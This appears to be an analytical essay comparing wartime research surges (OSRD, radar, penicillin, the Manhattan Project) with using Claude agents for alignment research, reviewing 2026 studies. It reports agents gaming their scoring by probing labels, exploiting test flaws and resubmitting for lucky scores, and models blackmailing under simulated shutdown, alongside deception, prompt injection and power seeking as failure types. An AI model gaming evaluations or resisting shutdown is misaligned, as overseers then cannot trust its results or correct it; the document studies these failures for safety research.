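OSRD grew out of the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which started in June 1940 with eight members and no precedent. Vannevar Bush led the NDRC and then OSRD, which absorbed it a year later and added medical research. According to Gross and Sampat, spending rose from $6.2 million in the first fiscal year to $167.5 million in the year to June 1945. At its peak, OSRD had only about 1,500 staff. Tens of thousands of scientists did the research at universities and companies under contract.

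### How OSRD started work quickly

One of NDRC's first jobs was to survey universities about their laboratories, staff and current research. Its members called the resulting list "the Bible" and used it throughout the war to choose contractors. They preferred institutions that could start with the fewest new people, buildings and instruments. This was fast, but it meant that MIT received 23% of the money and the California Institute of Technology 17%. NDRC's leaders went ahead even though they expected criticism for concentrating the money this way.

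Most ideas for weapons research came from small sections of specialists working with officers who knew the problem in the field. A section wrote a proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals every week and sent them to Bush for a final decision, though he could approve urgent ones immediately. OSRD then sent the contractor a letter of intent, and work began weeks or months before anyone signed a contract.

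OSRD's contracts were short, often about six months, with an informal understanding that it would renew them if the work was going well. Each contract stated a general objective and a date for the final report but let the researchers choose their methods, which Bush called "giving a man his head". OSRD was in effect buying research rather than a particular result, and the short terms gave it regular chances to stop funding the work.

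Companies needed more persuading than universities. Several firms refused to sign NDRC's first contracts, which let the government alone decide who would own any inventions. They would have been lending their best researchers at cost, and could have lost the right to use what those researchers invented. The revised terms gave a company the first right to a patent and the government a free licence for military use. OSRD kept the stricter terms for most university contracts, including those for the large new laboratories it paid for.

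Each division also worked with military liaison officers, who passed on information, arranged field tests and helped move a device into production. The military replaced these officers so often that the problem never fully went away. In field tests, soldiers sometimes misused a new device or drew the wrong conclusion. OSRD eventually sent scientists to the front with its equipment.

In medical research, by contrast, laboratories proposed their own projects, and outside committees of medical researchers gave each proposal a letter grade. This was the first sustained, large-scale use of peer review in biomedical research.

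### Radar, penicillin and malaria

When the radar programme began, physicists already understood how to send out radio waves and detect their reflections, but equipment for very short wavelengths was still too primitive for military use. In the autumn of 1940 a British mission brought the cavity magnetron, a compact and powerful source of microwaves, to the United States. MIT's new Radiation Laboratory began work with about 20 scientists on 10 November, months before the contract was final. By January it was testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT buildings, and it eventually grew to nearly 4,000 people.

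OSRD kept this work together. NDRC rejected a suggestion to divide it among several universities because a split would make the laboratory less efficient. It did move radar jamming to a separate laboratory at Harvard, which had different aims and stricter secrecy. The original laboratory mostly improved one technology step by step instead of developing several competing ones. Its staff had expected to hand finished models to manufacturers, but few companies knew how to build them. Manufacturers therefore sent engineers to the laboratory to learn, and the researchers followed their devices through production.

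The wartime work on natural penicillin was more about production than discovery. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, and a team at Oxford had since purified the active substance. Howard Florey, one of the team's leaders, went to the United States in 1941 because British companies could not make enough of it in wartime. An Agriculture Department laboratory worked on getting more penicillin from the mould, while drug companies worked on production. OSRD's medical committee persuaded reluctant companies to join, passed information between them and arranged clinical tests.

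In 1942 American firms made about 40 million units of penicillin a month, enough to treat about 40 patients. In June 1945 they made nearly 650 billion, enough for about 650,000. OSRD was only partly responsible for the increase, because the companies paid for much of the work themselves and another agency, the War Production Board, organized the expansion of the factories.

The synthetic programme sought the same molecule for the same patients, under the same committee. But the chemists did not know penicillin's structure, so they had to work that out before they could make it. Some promised results within months, but the work was harder than they expected, the British and American teams shared too little information, and there was not enough natural penicillin for their tests. OSRD closed the programme once natural penicillin was plentiful, though what the chemists had learned helped others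 develop important new penicillins in the 1950s.

The synthetic effort may even have slowed the natural one. Companies had less reason to build factories for growing mould if a synthetic drug might soon make those factories worthless. The usual argument for parallel approaches leaves out the risk that a method that might succeed soon will discourage investment in one that already works.

Malaria research was much easier to divide. The standard treatment, quinine, came from tree bark, and Japan's capture of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all the American supply. OSRD supported tests at many firms and universities, covering more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. A central survey catalogued the results, and companies could submit compounds in confidence.

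Soldiers took atabrine, which had been on sale before the war. They disliked its side effects, such as discoloured skin and stomach trouble, and generals were reluctant to force them to take it. In 1943 researchers established that it was safe and effective, and General Douglas MacArthur then more or less ordered his troops to use it. Malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944. Chloroquine became extremely important after the war, but during the war the programme contributed good evidence about a drug that doctors already had.

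### Four conditions for success

These cases suggest four conditions for a successful surge: a mature scientific base, a recognizable goal, a committed user and a way to test results. The table shows roughly how well each programme met them at the start.

| Programme | Scientific base | Goal | User | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Basic physics known, key component available | Sets that work at short wavelengths | Army and Navy | Whether a set detects ships and aircraft |
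| Natural penicillin | Purified drug available in tiny amounts | Far more doses | Military hospitals | Output and patients' recovery |
| Synthetic penicillin | Structure of the molecule unknown | The same drug without the mould | Military hospitals | Comparison with natural penicillin |
| Malaria drugs | Some drugs known, disease only partly understood | A safe substitute for quinine | Military, with reluctant soldiers | Animal tests, then human trials |

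The strongest evidence for the first condition is the contrast between the two penicillin programmes, since they were alike in most other respects. James Conant, Bush's deputy, drew the same conclusion from the whole war. He wrote that the time for basic research was before a crisis, and that during one "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account".

A recognizable goal lets people agree on when they have finished, and a test lets them check whether a particular candidate meets it. The malaria programme shows the value of a test that is easy to run on many candidates. It tested 14,000 compounds in animals, which nobody could have done in patients, and fewer than 1% went on to tests in people. The user matters too, since Atabrine was effective but did little good while soldiers would not take it.

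In an emergency, it seems sensible to give a promising but immature field enough money to find out whether it deserves a surge. When NDRC took over fission research in 1940, physicists still had to measure basic constants, and NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether the work was worth funding. They asked an independent group of physicists, who recommended a much stronger effort but expected it to take years. NDRC spent only a few hundred thousand dollars until results in Britain and the United States made a bomb look feasible.

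### The case against new Manhattan Projects

In *Technology policy and global warming*, Mowery, Nelson and Martin argue that the Manhattan and Apollo projects are poor models for research on climate change. Both projects had a specific technical goal, and the government was in effect the only customer. New energy technology has to suit millions of buyers around the world, including power companies, car makers and dairy farmers. It may have to run for decades, and it usually replaces equipment that already works and is often cheaper at first.

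Mowery and colleagues prefer decentralized examples, such as American agricultural research, which had local stations and advisers who showed farmers how to use new methods. In early computing, several federal agencies paid for research, and the armed forces bought the first products at high prices, which gave companies time to improve them. France and Britain also had prototype computer networks by the early 1970s, but the American one stood out, partly because public money had connected so many different institutions to it.

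Gross and Sampat agree with most of this but reply that OSRD faced some of the same difficulties. It had many customers, and radar was useful only after the military had trained operators and changed its tactics. They accept that climate change is still a different kind of problem, since private firms would have to buy and install most of the solutions, and countries would need to cooperate far more than the wartime allies did.

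Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, objects to the Manhattan Project as a model for almost anything. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, he argues that secrecy shaped the whole project. Vannevar Bush kept the project from Congress and told Roosevelt it would cost $400 million, about a fifth of the final cost.

The aim also changed. The project's founders feared a German bomb and wanted one of their own to deter its use. Those in charge came to assume they would use the bomb whether or not the enemy had one, and their attention moved from Germany to Japan. Scientists in Chicago tried to reopen the question of whether to use it near the end, but nobody in power took their proposals seriously. Officials also gave little thought to what would follow the war, and the United States came out of it without a coherent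 policy on atomic energy.

Wellerstein would accept another Manhattan Project only against a threat comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb. Many people who worry about misaligned AI believe they face such a threat, so this objection may not deter them. The warning about changing aims still applies, because a company could secretly assemble thousands of agents for safety research and later use them to make its models more capable, and few outsiders would know.

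### Surges that disappointed

Suppose governments had launched 40 crash programmes, all with large budgets and forceful directors, and ten had succeeded. Anyone who studied only those ten would find a large budget and a forceful director every time, although the other 30 had them too. Studying OSRD partly avoids this problem because its failures are on record as well as its successes. However, much of that record comes from people who worked there, and Gross and Sampat warn that some of them wrote to influence postwar science policy. The four conditions also need to be tested on a case that was not used to derive them.

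The "war on cancer" is a good example of a crash programme. *Cancer Research and The $90 Billion Metaphor* notes that the name was never official and came from news reports and debates. But President Nixon himself compared the effort to earlier surges in January 1971, when he called for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" (quoted in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*). He signed the National Cancer Act that December. According to History News Network's *The "War on Cancer" at 50* (2021), he promised $1.6 billion over three years and a cure by 1976.

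The programme had money, political support and patients who badly wanted it to succeed. Doctors could test new treatments in clinical trials. But scientists did not know why cancer cells grow out of control. Sol Spiegelman, who directed cancer research at Columbia University, compared the effort to "trying to land a man on the moon without knowing Newton’s laws of gravity" (quoted in Bunk's *Richard Nixon’s war on cancer has lessons for Biden’s new push*). By August 1975, NBC News was reporting that some scientists and doctors considered the programme a costly error (Retro Report later reused the broadcast).

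Benno Schmidt, the investment banker who chaired the panel behind the Act, recalled in 1995 that it had been clear the field needed basic research before anyone could hope for cures. Mowery and colleagues report that Congress nevertheless pressed for contracts with fixed deliverables and timetables. OSRD's contracts had left researchers free to choose their methods, even though the underlying science was usually more developed.

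The money still helped cancer research. Within ten years researchers had found the first cancer-causing genes in human cells, and about a third of cancer patients now receive treatments that use the immune system. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre whose leaders helped to pass the Act, credits it with paying for the tools behind such advances. It's hard to say how many of them would have happened without the Act. They took decades of sustained research, and a team with a year to work could not have waited for them.

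The German wartime nuclear programme was hardly a surge, so it cannot show how a full-scale effort fails. Wellerstein describes it as exploratory and says Germany never committed the people or resources for a real bomb programme. The war on cancer is a more useful example of a failed surge because it had most of what a surge needs except the science.

### Is alignment ready for one?

Alignment meets the user condition better than climate research does. A company that finds a way to make its models more reliable can use it on its next model, much as the Army used the bomb it had paid for. The comparison fails if the company's rivals also have to adopt the method and it makes their models slower or more expensive. The rivals would then resemble the power companies and car makers that Mowery and colleagues have in mind.

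The goal is harder to recognize in alignment. Friederich and Dung (2026), in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, argue that people too often treat alignment as something a system either has or lacks, as mainly a technical problem, and as easy to turn into measurable targets. They think each of these assumptions may be false, and that the Manhattan project framing may encourage irresponsibly fast AI development. Großmann (2026) goes further in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that people's values are not stable enough to define alignment, and that the problem is not solvable even when someone defines alignment concretely. Safety would then require continuing work with no end point.

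Jan Leike, who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, proposes a more limited goal in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argues that people need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. This gives a surge a more definite target. It is also easier to check whether the model does good research than whether it can be trusted.

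Whether the scientific base is mature enough is more disputed. An older forum essay, *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, imagines dozens of top AI scientists starting a crash programme with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Its author doubts that they would succeed within a few years, because nobody has a good enough roadmap. A commenter explains how physicists in the Manhattan Project were better off. For a uranium bomb, the main unknowns were two numbers, the amount of uranium-235 needed and the rate at which plants could produce it:

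time needed = uranium-235 per bomb / production per year

In 1942, Groves found that estimates of the fissile material needed for a bomb were so uncertain that producing enough might have taken anywhere from one year to ten, but the physicists knew what to measure to narrow the range. Nobody can do a similar calculation for alignment. This comparison slightly overstates how well the physicists understood their problem, because it leaves out the unexpected trouble they had with plutonium in 1944.

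Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the strongest version of this view. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare alignment to alchemy, a field in its infancy. Early submarines often flooded or exploded, and engineers learned from the wrecks, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity cannot learn to align AI this way. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, was also pessimistic in December 2024. Wentworth had hoped the field would settle on a shared framework and then progress much faster, but wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* that this hope was "basically dead".

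Leike, by contrast, concludes that alignment increasingly looks solvable. His evidence comes from an auditing agent that Anthropic uses to test its models. The agent puts a model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A separate model then judges the result. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. Fairly simple changes to the training data and rewards almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which had included blackmail. Leike calls the audit very imperfect but the best measure available.

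Others have become more optimistic for similar reasons. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because current methods seemed likely to be enough. The next month David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%. Language models learn a lot about human values from their training text, which researchers in 2019 could not count on.

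The two sides disagree most about whether developers will get to learn from their mistakes. Garriga-Alonso thinks they will, because new models are expensive and progress has been smooth, so no single model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else. This argument is weakest in crunch time, when progress is fastest by definition. A company might then have only weeks to study a failure before it has a more capable model.

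Even the optimists concede that the hardest part of the problem is unsolved. Leike says alignment is still in "easy mode" as long as people can read and understand what models produce, and that nobody has solved it for models whose actions people cannot follow. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in a November 2025 essay titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that many safety methods start to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

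In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research, such as deciding what would count as evidence that a model is safe, is harder to check because people mostly have to judge it by thinking about it. Carlsmith hopes that automating the empirical work will help with the conceptual work.

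The four conditions fit empirical work on current models fairly well. Deception in a known set of situations is a recognizable problem, the company has a use for the solution, and researchers can measure whether a new training method reduces the deception. Anthropic already has agents doing this kind of research. The conditions fit much less well when the question is whether a model would stay honest once it was far more capable than the people testing it. On that question, the field looks more like cancer research in 1971, and Leike reports little progress on hard tasks that people cannot score reliably.

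A company would do better to plan a portfolio like OSRD's than a single Manhattan Project for alignment. It could put most of its agents on problems with good tests, and give the conceptual work a smaller, steadier budget well before crunch time, as NDRC did with fission. Some agents should also test existing safety methods. The malaria drug Atabrine was already on the market when OSRD began looking for a better one, and Atabrine was still the drug that protected the troops.

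## What have AI agents achieved as alignment researchers?

Twice in 2026, Anthropic gave teams of Claude agents an alignment problem that could be scored automatically, and both times the agents beat the human researchers they were compared with. But the conditions favoured the agents, and agents have done much worse on research that has no ready-made score.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

The first experiment, from April, was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used small open models, with the strong model about eight times the size of the weak one. In the main task, the strong model had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

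A student that copies its teacher exactly also copies the teacher's mistakes. A strong student may do better, because it has learned things in its earlier training that the teacher never did. The researchers measured the improvement as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (*S* − *T*) / (*C* − *T*)

Here *T* is the teacher's accuracy, *S* is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher's labels, and *C* is the student's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, and the student gets 65% with the teacher's labels and 80% with correct labels (invented figures), the PGR is 0.25.

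Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started with the authors' code for the earlier methods and could invent new ones. One method they invented, which scored 0.78, used the untrained student's predictions as a second source to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong. It trained the student on the corrected labels, then used the improved student to correct them again.

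### Vague directions and shared notes

Each of the nine agents began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine began with no suggestions. Its members soon converged on a few ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, and they progressed more slowly than the first team. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the second team still reached almost three times the human score.

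Wen and colleagues tracked the crowding by sorting the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculating the Shannon entropy, which is higher when agents are spread more evenly:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of agents working on family *i*. Nine agents in nine different families give about 3.2 bits, and nine agents in one family give zero. Entropy fell quickly in the team without suggestions and held up much better in the other. A line or two of different instructions was enough to spread out copies of the same model.

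In development runs, agents did worse when the researchers gave them more detailed instructions. One version prescribed a fixed sequence of steps: propose ideas, plan, write code, test it, train a model and analyse the results. Agents did better without prescribed steps because they could first run a small experiment to check whether an idea's main assumption was true. Giving them a long list of specific ideas, which Claude had written in advance, also led to much worse results. OSRD's wartime contracts similarly set an objective and let the contracted researchers choose the method. The comparisons of agent instructions were not repeated at full scale, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between the two teams.

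The agents posted findings to a shared forum and saved their code in a common store. Copying all the findings into each agent's workspace worked better than letting agents search a remote database by keyword. An agent with all the findings could come across a result it would not have known to search for.

### Problems with the 0.97

The researchers tested two of the agents' ideas on new subjects. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 at judging computer code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. This second idea relied on the student's judgements before training, which were much less accurate for code.

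A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues say the trial used the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method was apparently not part of it. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless reports that the winning method failed, and Anthropic's summary also says the trial used the agents' most effective method. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's own opinions too crudely, by asking it only to choose A or B.

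The agents also exploited flaws in the scoring. In maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some found correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained a model many times with different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

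Anthropic says it disqualified such entries. But agents could submit unlimited predictions, so even agents that didn't cheat were choosing their methods by their scores on the test data. Some of the 0.97 is probably due to luck and overfitting. The maths result is better evidence that the winning method works, because the agents had developed the method on chatbot replies rather than maths.

### Fixing ten alignment failures

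The second study, from August, was closer to the work of making a model safe for release. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each of ten common failures. The agents read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and each team could work for up to 48 hours.

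On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. This pushed agents towards methods that worked on every benchmark.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
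|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information it should not | 57% |
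| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Adds claims its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The researchers had made cheating harder than it was in April. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. They also had to describe each method before training, and a separate Claude model checked that the code matched the description. A later review still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

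For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The methods the researchers chose for further tests still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also reduced nearly every failure in Petri, an automated audit in which one model generates situations that could lead another to misbehave.

### How the agents compared with safety researchers

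For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each. For each of the seven failures, the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

The people could not test or revise their ideas, while each team of agents made about 150 scored attempts and kept the best. For three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Some of those ideas might have worked after one round of corrections. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is indirect, and see it as evidence for dividing the work so that agents find promising methods and people refine them.

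The figures for deception can also mislead. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while people closed 20%. The first figure averages the best method from each run, but the second averages six people's proposals, good and bad. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both used much the same idea, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. So on this failure the agents' advantage seems to have come largely from repeated testing and refinement.

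Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference, even when five agents each got a different one. This seems to contradict April's result, but the April suggestions were vague, and specific ideas did badly then too. Variety may also matter less when a working method has already been published. In August, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. Sharing results probably still helped. A sycophancy team closed 23% of the gap with the forum and 17% without it, though the researchers ran each version only once.

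### A weaker model training a stronger one

The August study also tried a small version of the companies' plan to have each generation of AI align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

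The result is encouraging but narrow. Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the Petri score, while Anthropic's full training had to address much more than these ten failures. The early model had also already received some alignment training. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the extensive reinforcement learning that companies use to make models better at other tasks.

In the main experiments with small models, the check for damage to general abilities was weak because it generally could not detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, and for five failures it fell by 9.5 to 12 points, but all of these methods passed. The study therefore shows only that the fixes did not cause a collapse in capabilities, although Anthropic says in its summary that they did not degrade capabilities.

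### Can agents choose good experiments?

Both studies measured skill at choosing experiments together with coding skill and the ability to run many trials. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to isolate skill at choosing experiments. The model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming. Each of the eight AI research tasks allows 40 hours on one chip. They recruited 24 experts to attempt the same tasks with the same coding agent, and compared each model with the best expert on each task.

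The efficiency multiplier compares how many chip-hours an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months. Recent models therefore catch up with the expert much sooner but don't finish far ahead, which is still valuable to a team with a deadline.

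None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, and 72% of those combined existing parts, so 40 chip-hours may be too little to invent one. The models' clearer weakness was in judging results. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, whereas the strongest experts first measured how much a score varied between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

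Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, which made them more like ordinary research. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts could always see the scoring method, so their efficiency might have fallen as much without it.

### Research without a score

Agents have done worse when they had to invent something or manage a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement reported in that recent paper.

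Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, and colleagues gave an agent the research questions behind two conference papers, and asked each paper's authors to judge the agent's work. The agent had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article from Nature Portfolio, reports that the agent scored 2 out of 6 on one and 1 out of 6 on the other. It ran hundreds of experiments, wrote a respectable literature review and did not cheat. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed, reviewed its own work too leniently, and left much of its time and computing unused.

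The agent used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well on the ten alignment failures. Two papers are a small sample, and their authors may have preferred their own approach to the question. One outside expert thought tighter controls on the agent would have fixed some of its problems. Still, such a large gap between the same model's results in two uses suggests the automatic score was responsible for much of the success in the August study.

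Tests of ordinary research work also find a shortfall. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The first round tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and the leaders scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Newer models were available by November, but Hong (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) found that none of the six tested, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

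### From scored problems to vague ones

With an automatic score, an agent can see which of its 150 attempts to keep and can spot a bad idea before spending a week on it. Without one, it has to judge its own work, which Kapoor's agent did badly. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments may make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work. That may be true where a computer can pick out the winner, but otherwise someone has to read every attempt.

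People don't always agree on the winner either. When Anthropic built TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals (unrelated to TasteVal), experienced researchers' first preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Anthropic improved agreement by having the raters discuss their choices and dropping those they were unsure about. It estimates that researchers agree with the final answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model it tested, matched those answers 60% of the time.

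Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because they hope it will help overcome this difficulty. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train a model on people's imperfect judgements of "fuzzier" work, such as planning a research project. The model might then judge such work better than those people do, and its evaluations could guide other agents on problems that have no automatic score.

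The argument holds only if a method that works on scored problems also works on vague ones. One of the two ideas tested did not even transfer from chatbot replies to code. Researchers also need correct labels to calculate a PGR, but people only partly agree on the answers to questions such as which project is worth doing. Researchers could not easily tell whether a model had learned to judge research or merely to please the raters.

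Some questions about research get clear answers later, such as how well a proposed experiment will turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and the best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random noise. A method that improved those predictions using only weak labels would be better evidence for the argument than another high score on chatbot replies.

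## Does adding AI agents meet the same limits as adding people?

Los Alamos hired as fast as it could find physicists, machinists and housing, and its working population still took about nine months to double. A company with enough chips can start thousands of extra agents almost at once, so many of the limits that slowed the wartime laboratories disappear. The remaining limits are the effort of fitting separate pieces of work together, the computing power that experiments need, and the time of the people who decide what to study.

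### Two kinds of labour

| | Wartime staff | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Radar and other war work competed for the same physicists | The company starts more copies, if it has the chips |
| Training | Years for a physicist | Broad knowledge from the start, but none of the project |
| Housing | Dormitories and family homes limited hiring | Data centres and electricity |
| Fatigue | People need sleep and leave | No sleep, but very long sessions become less productive |
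| Turnover | Manhattan Project workers stayed four or five months on average | Sessions end within hours, and new ones replace them at once |
| Memory | People carry experience from task to task | A new session has only what earlier ones wrote down |
| Copying | Nobody could make a second von Neumann | Any number of copies, all with the same weaknesses |
| Cost | Wages, housing and transport | About $22 an hour in Anthropic's April experiment |

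Unlike human teams, AI agents can lose all memory of a project every few hours. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. They worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 sessions, which averaged at most about three hours each. Agents began each session with no memory of the project and spent a good deal of time getting oriented, so Carlini told them to keep detailed progress notes. A wartime laboratory could not have replaced its whole staff every three hours, but the agents still produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, and their compiler can build the Linux operating system's kernel.

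Losing its earlier conversation can even help an agent. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) took programs that an agent had been writing for 8 to 12 hours and compared continuing the old session with giving the same code to a fresh session that had no conversation history. The fresh session was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons. In one, the old session spent that hour rechecking a single feature and six hours later still passed the same tests, while fresh sessions gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour. In most comparisons, though, the old and fresh sessions ended close together.

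### Brooks's law

In 1975 Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, published what became known as Brooks's law. In the wording O'Reilly gives, "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks had two main reasons. New people have to learn the project, and the people who teach them are the ones who would otherwise be finishing it. A larger team also has more communication to do. Among *n* workers, the number of possible pairs is

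*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Nine workers have 36 possible pairs, and 1,000 have 499,500.

The first reason is much weaker for agents. They arrive knowing the programming language and the published research, and a thousand of them can read the same notes without taking up a colleague's time. But somebody has to write those notes and keep them accurate. If a safety team's reasoning were mostly in its members' heads, its few experts would still have to stop and explain the project just when they were busiest.

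Communication is still a problem, but the formula counts every possible conversation, and a sensible organization needs only some of them. If every worker reports only to a coordinator, 1,000 workers need 1,000 links. Incident command similarly limits the number of links each leader has. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) describes a team of agents with specialists around one lead, based on Brooks's suggestion that software teams should resemble surgical teams. The team did about as well as other multi-agent designs that processed similar amounts of text, but it took longer.

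Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, first gave all its agents equal status, according to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). The agents claimed tasks in a shared file, which they locked while using it. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. With no agent in charge, they also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then had some agents plan and others carry out single tasks without communicating with one another. Hundreds of agents could then work on the same code, and in about a week they wrote a web browser of more than a million lines. Lin also removed a role that Cursor had created to combine the agents' work, because it caused more bottlenecks than it solved.

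Work can be divided only if the task has separate parts. Carlini's agents worked well in parallel while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with an existing, reliable compiler and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler, so that each agent could look for bugs in different files. Groves could not have divided the plutonium problem of 1944 that way, because every gun design failed for the same reason.

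### What happened when researchers added agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, and gave teams and single agents the same overall budget. Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent, because one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed operations. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every team design did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70%.

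Kim and colleagues also found that the number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, rose roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling the team more than tripled the turns. They concluded that with more than three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for thinking. A company in a surge could increase the budget, so this is not a general limit on team size. The study also used models that are now about a year old and tested at most nine agents.

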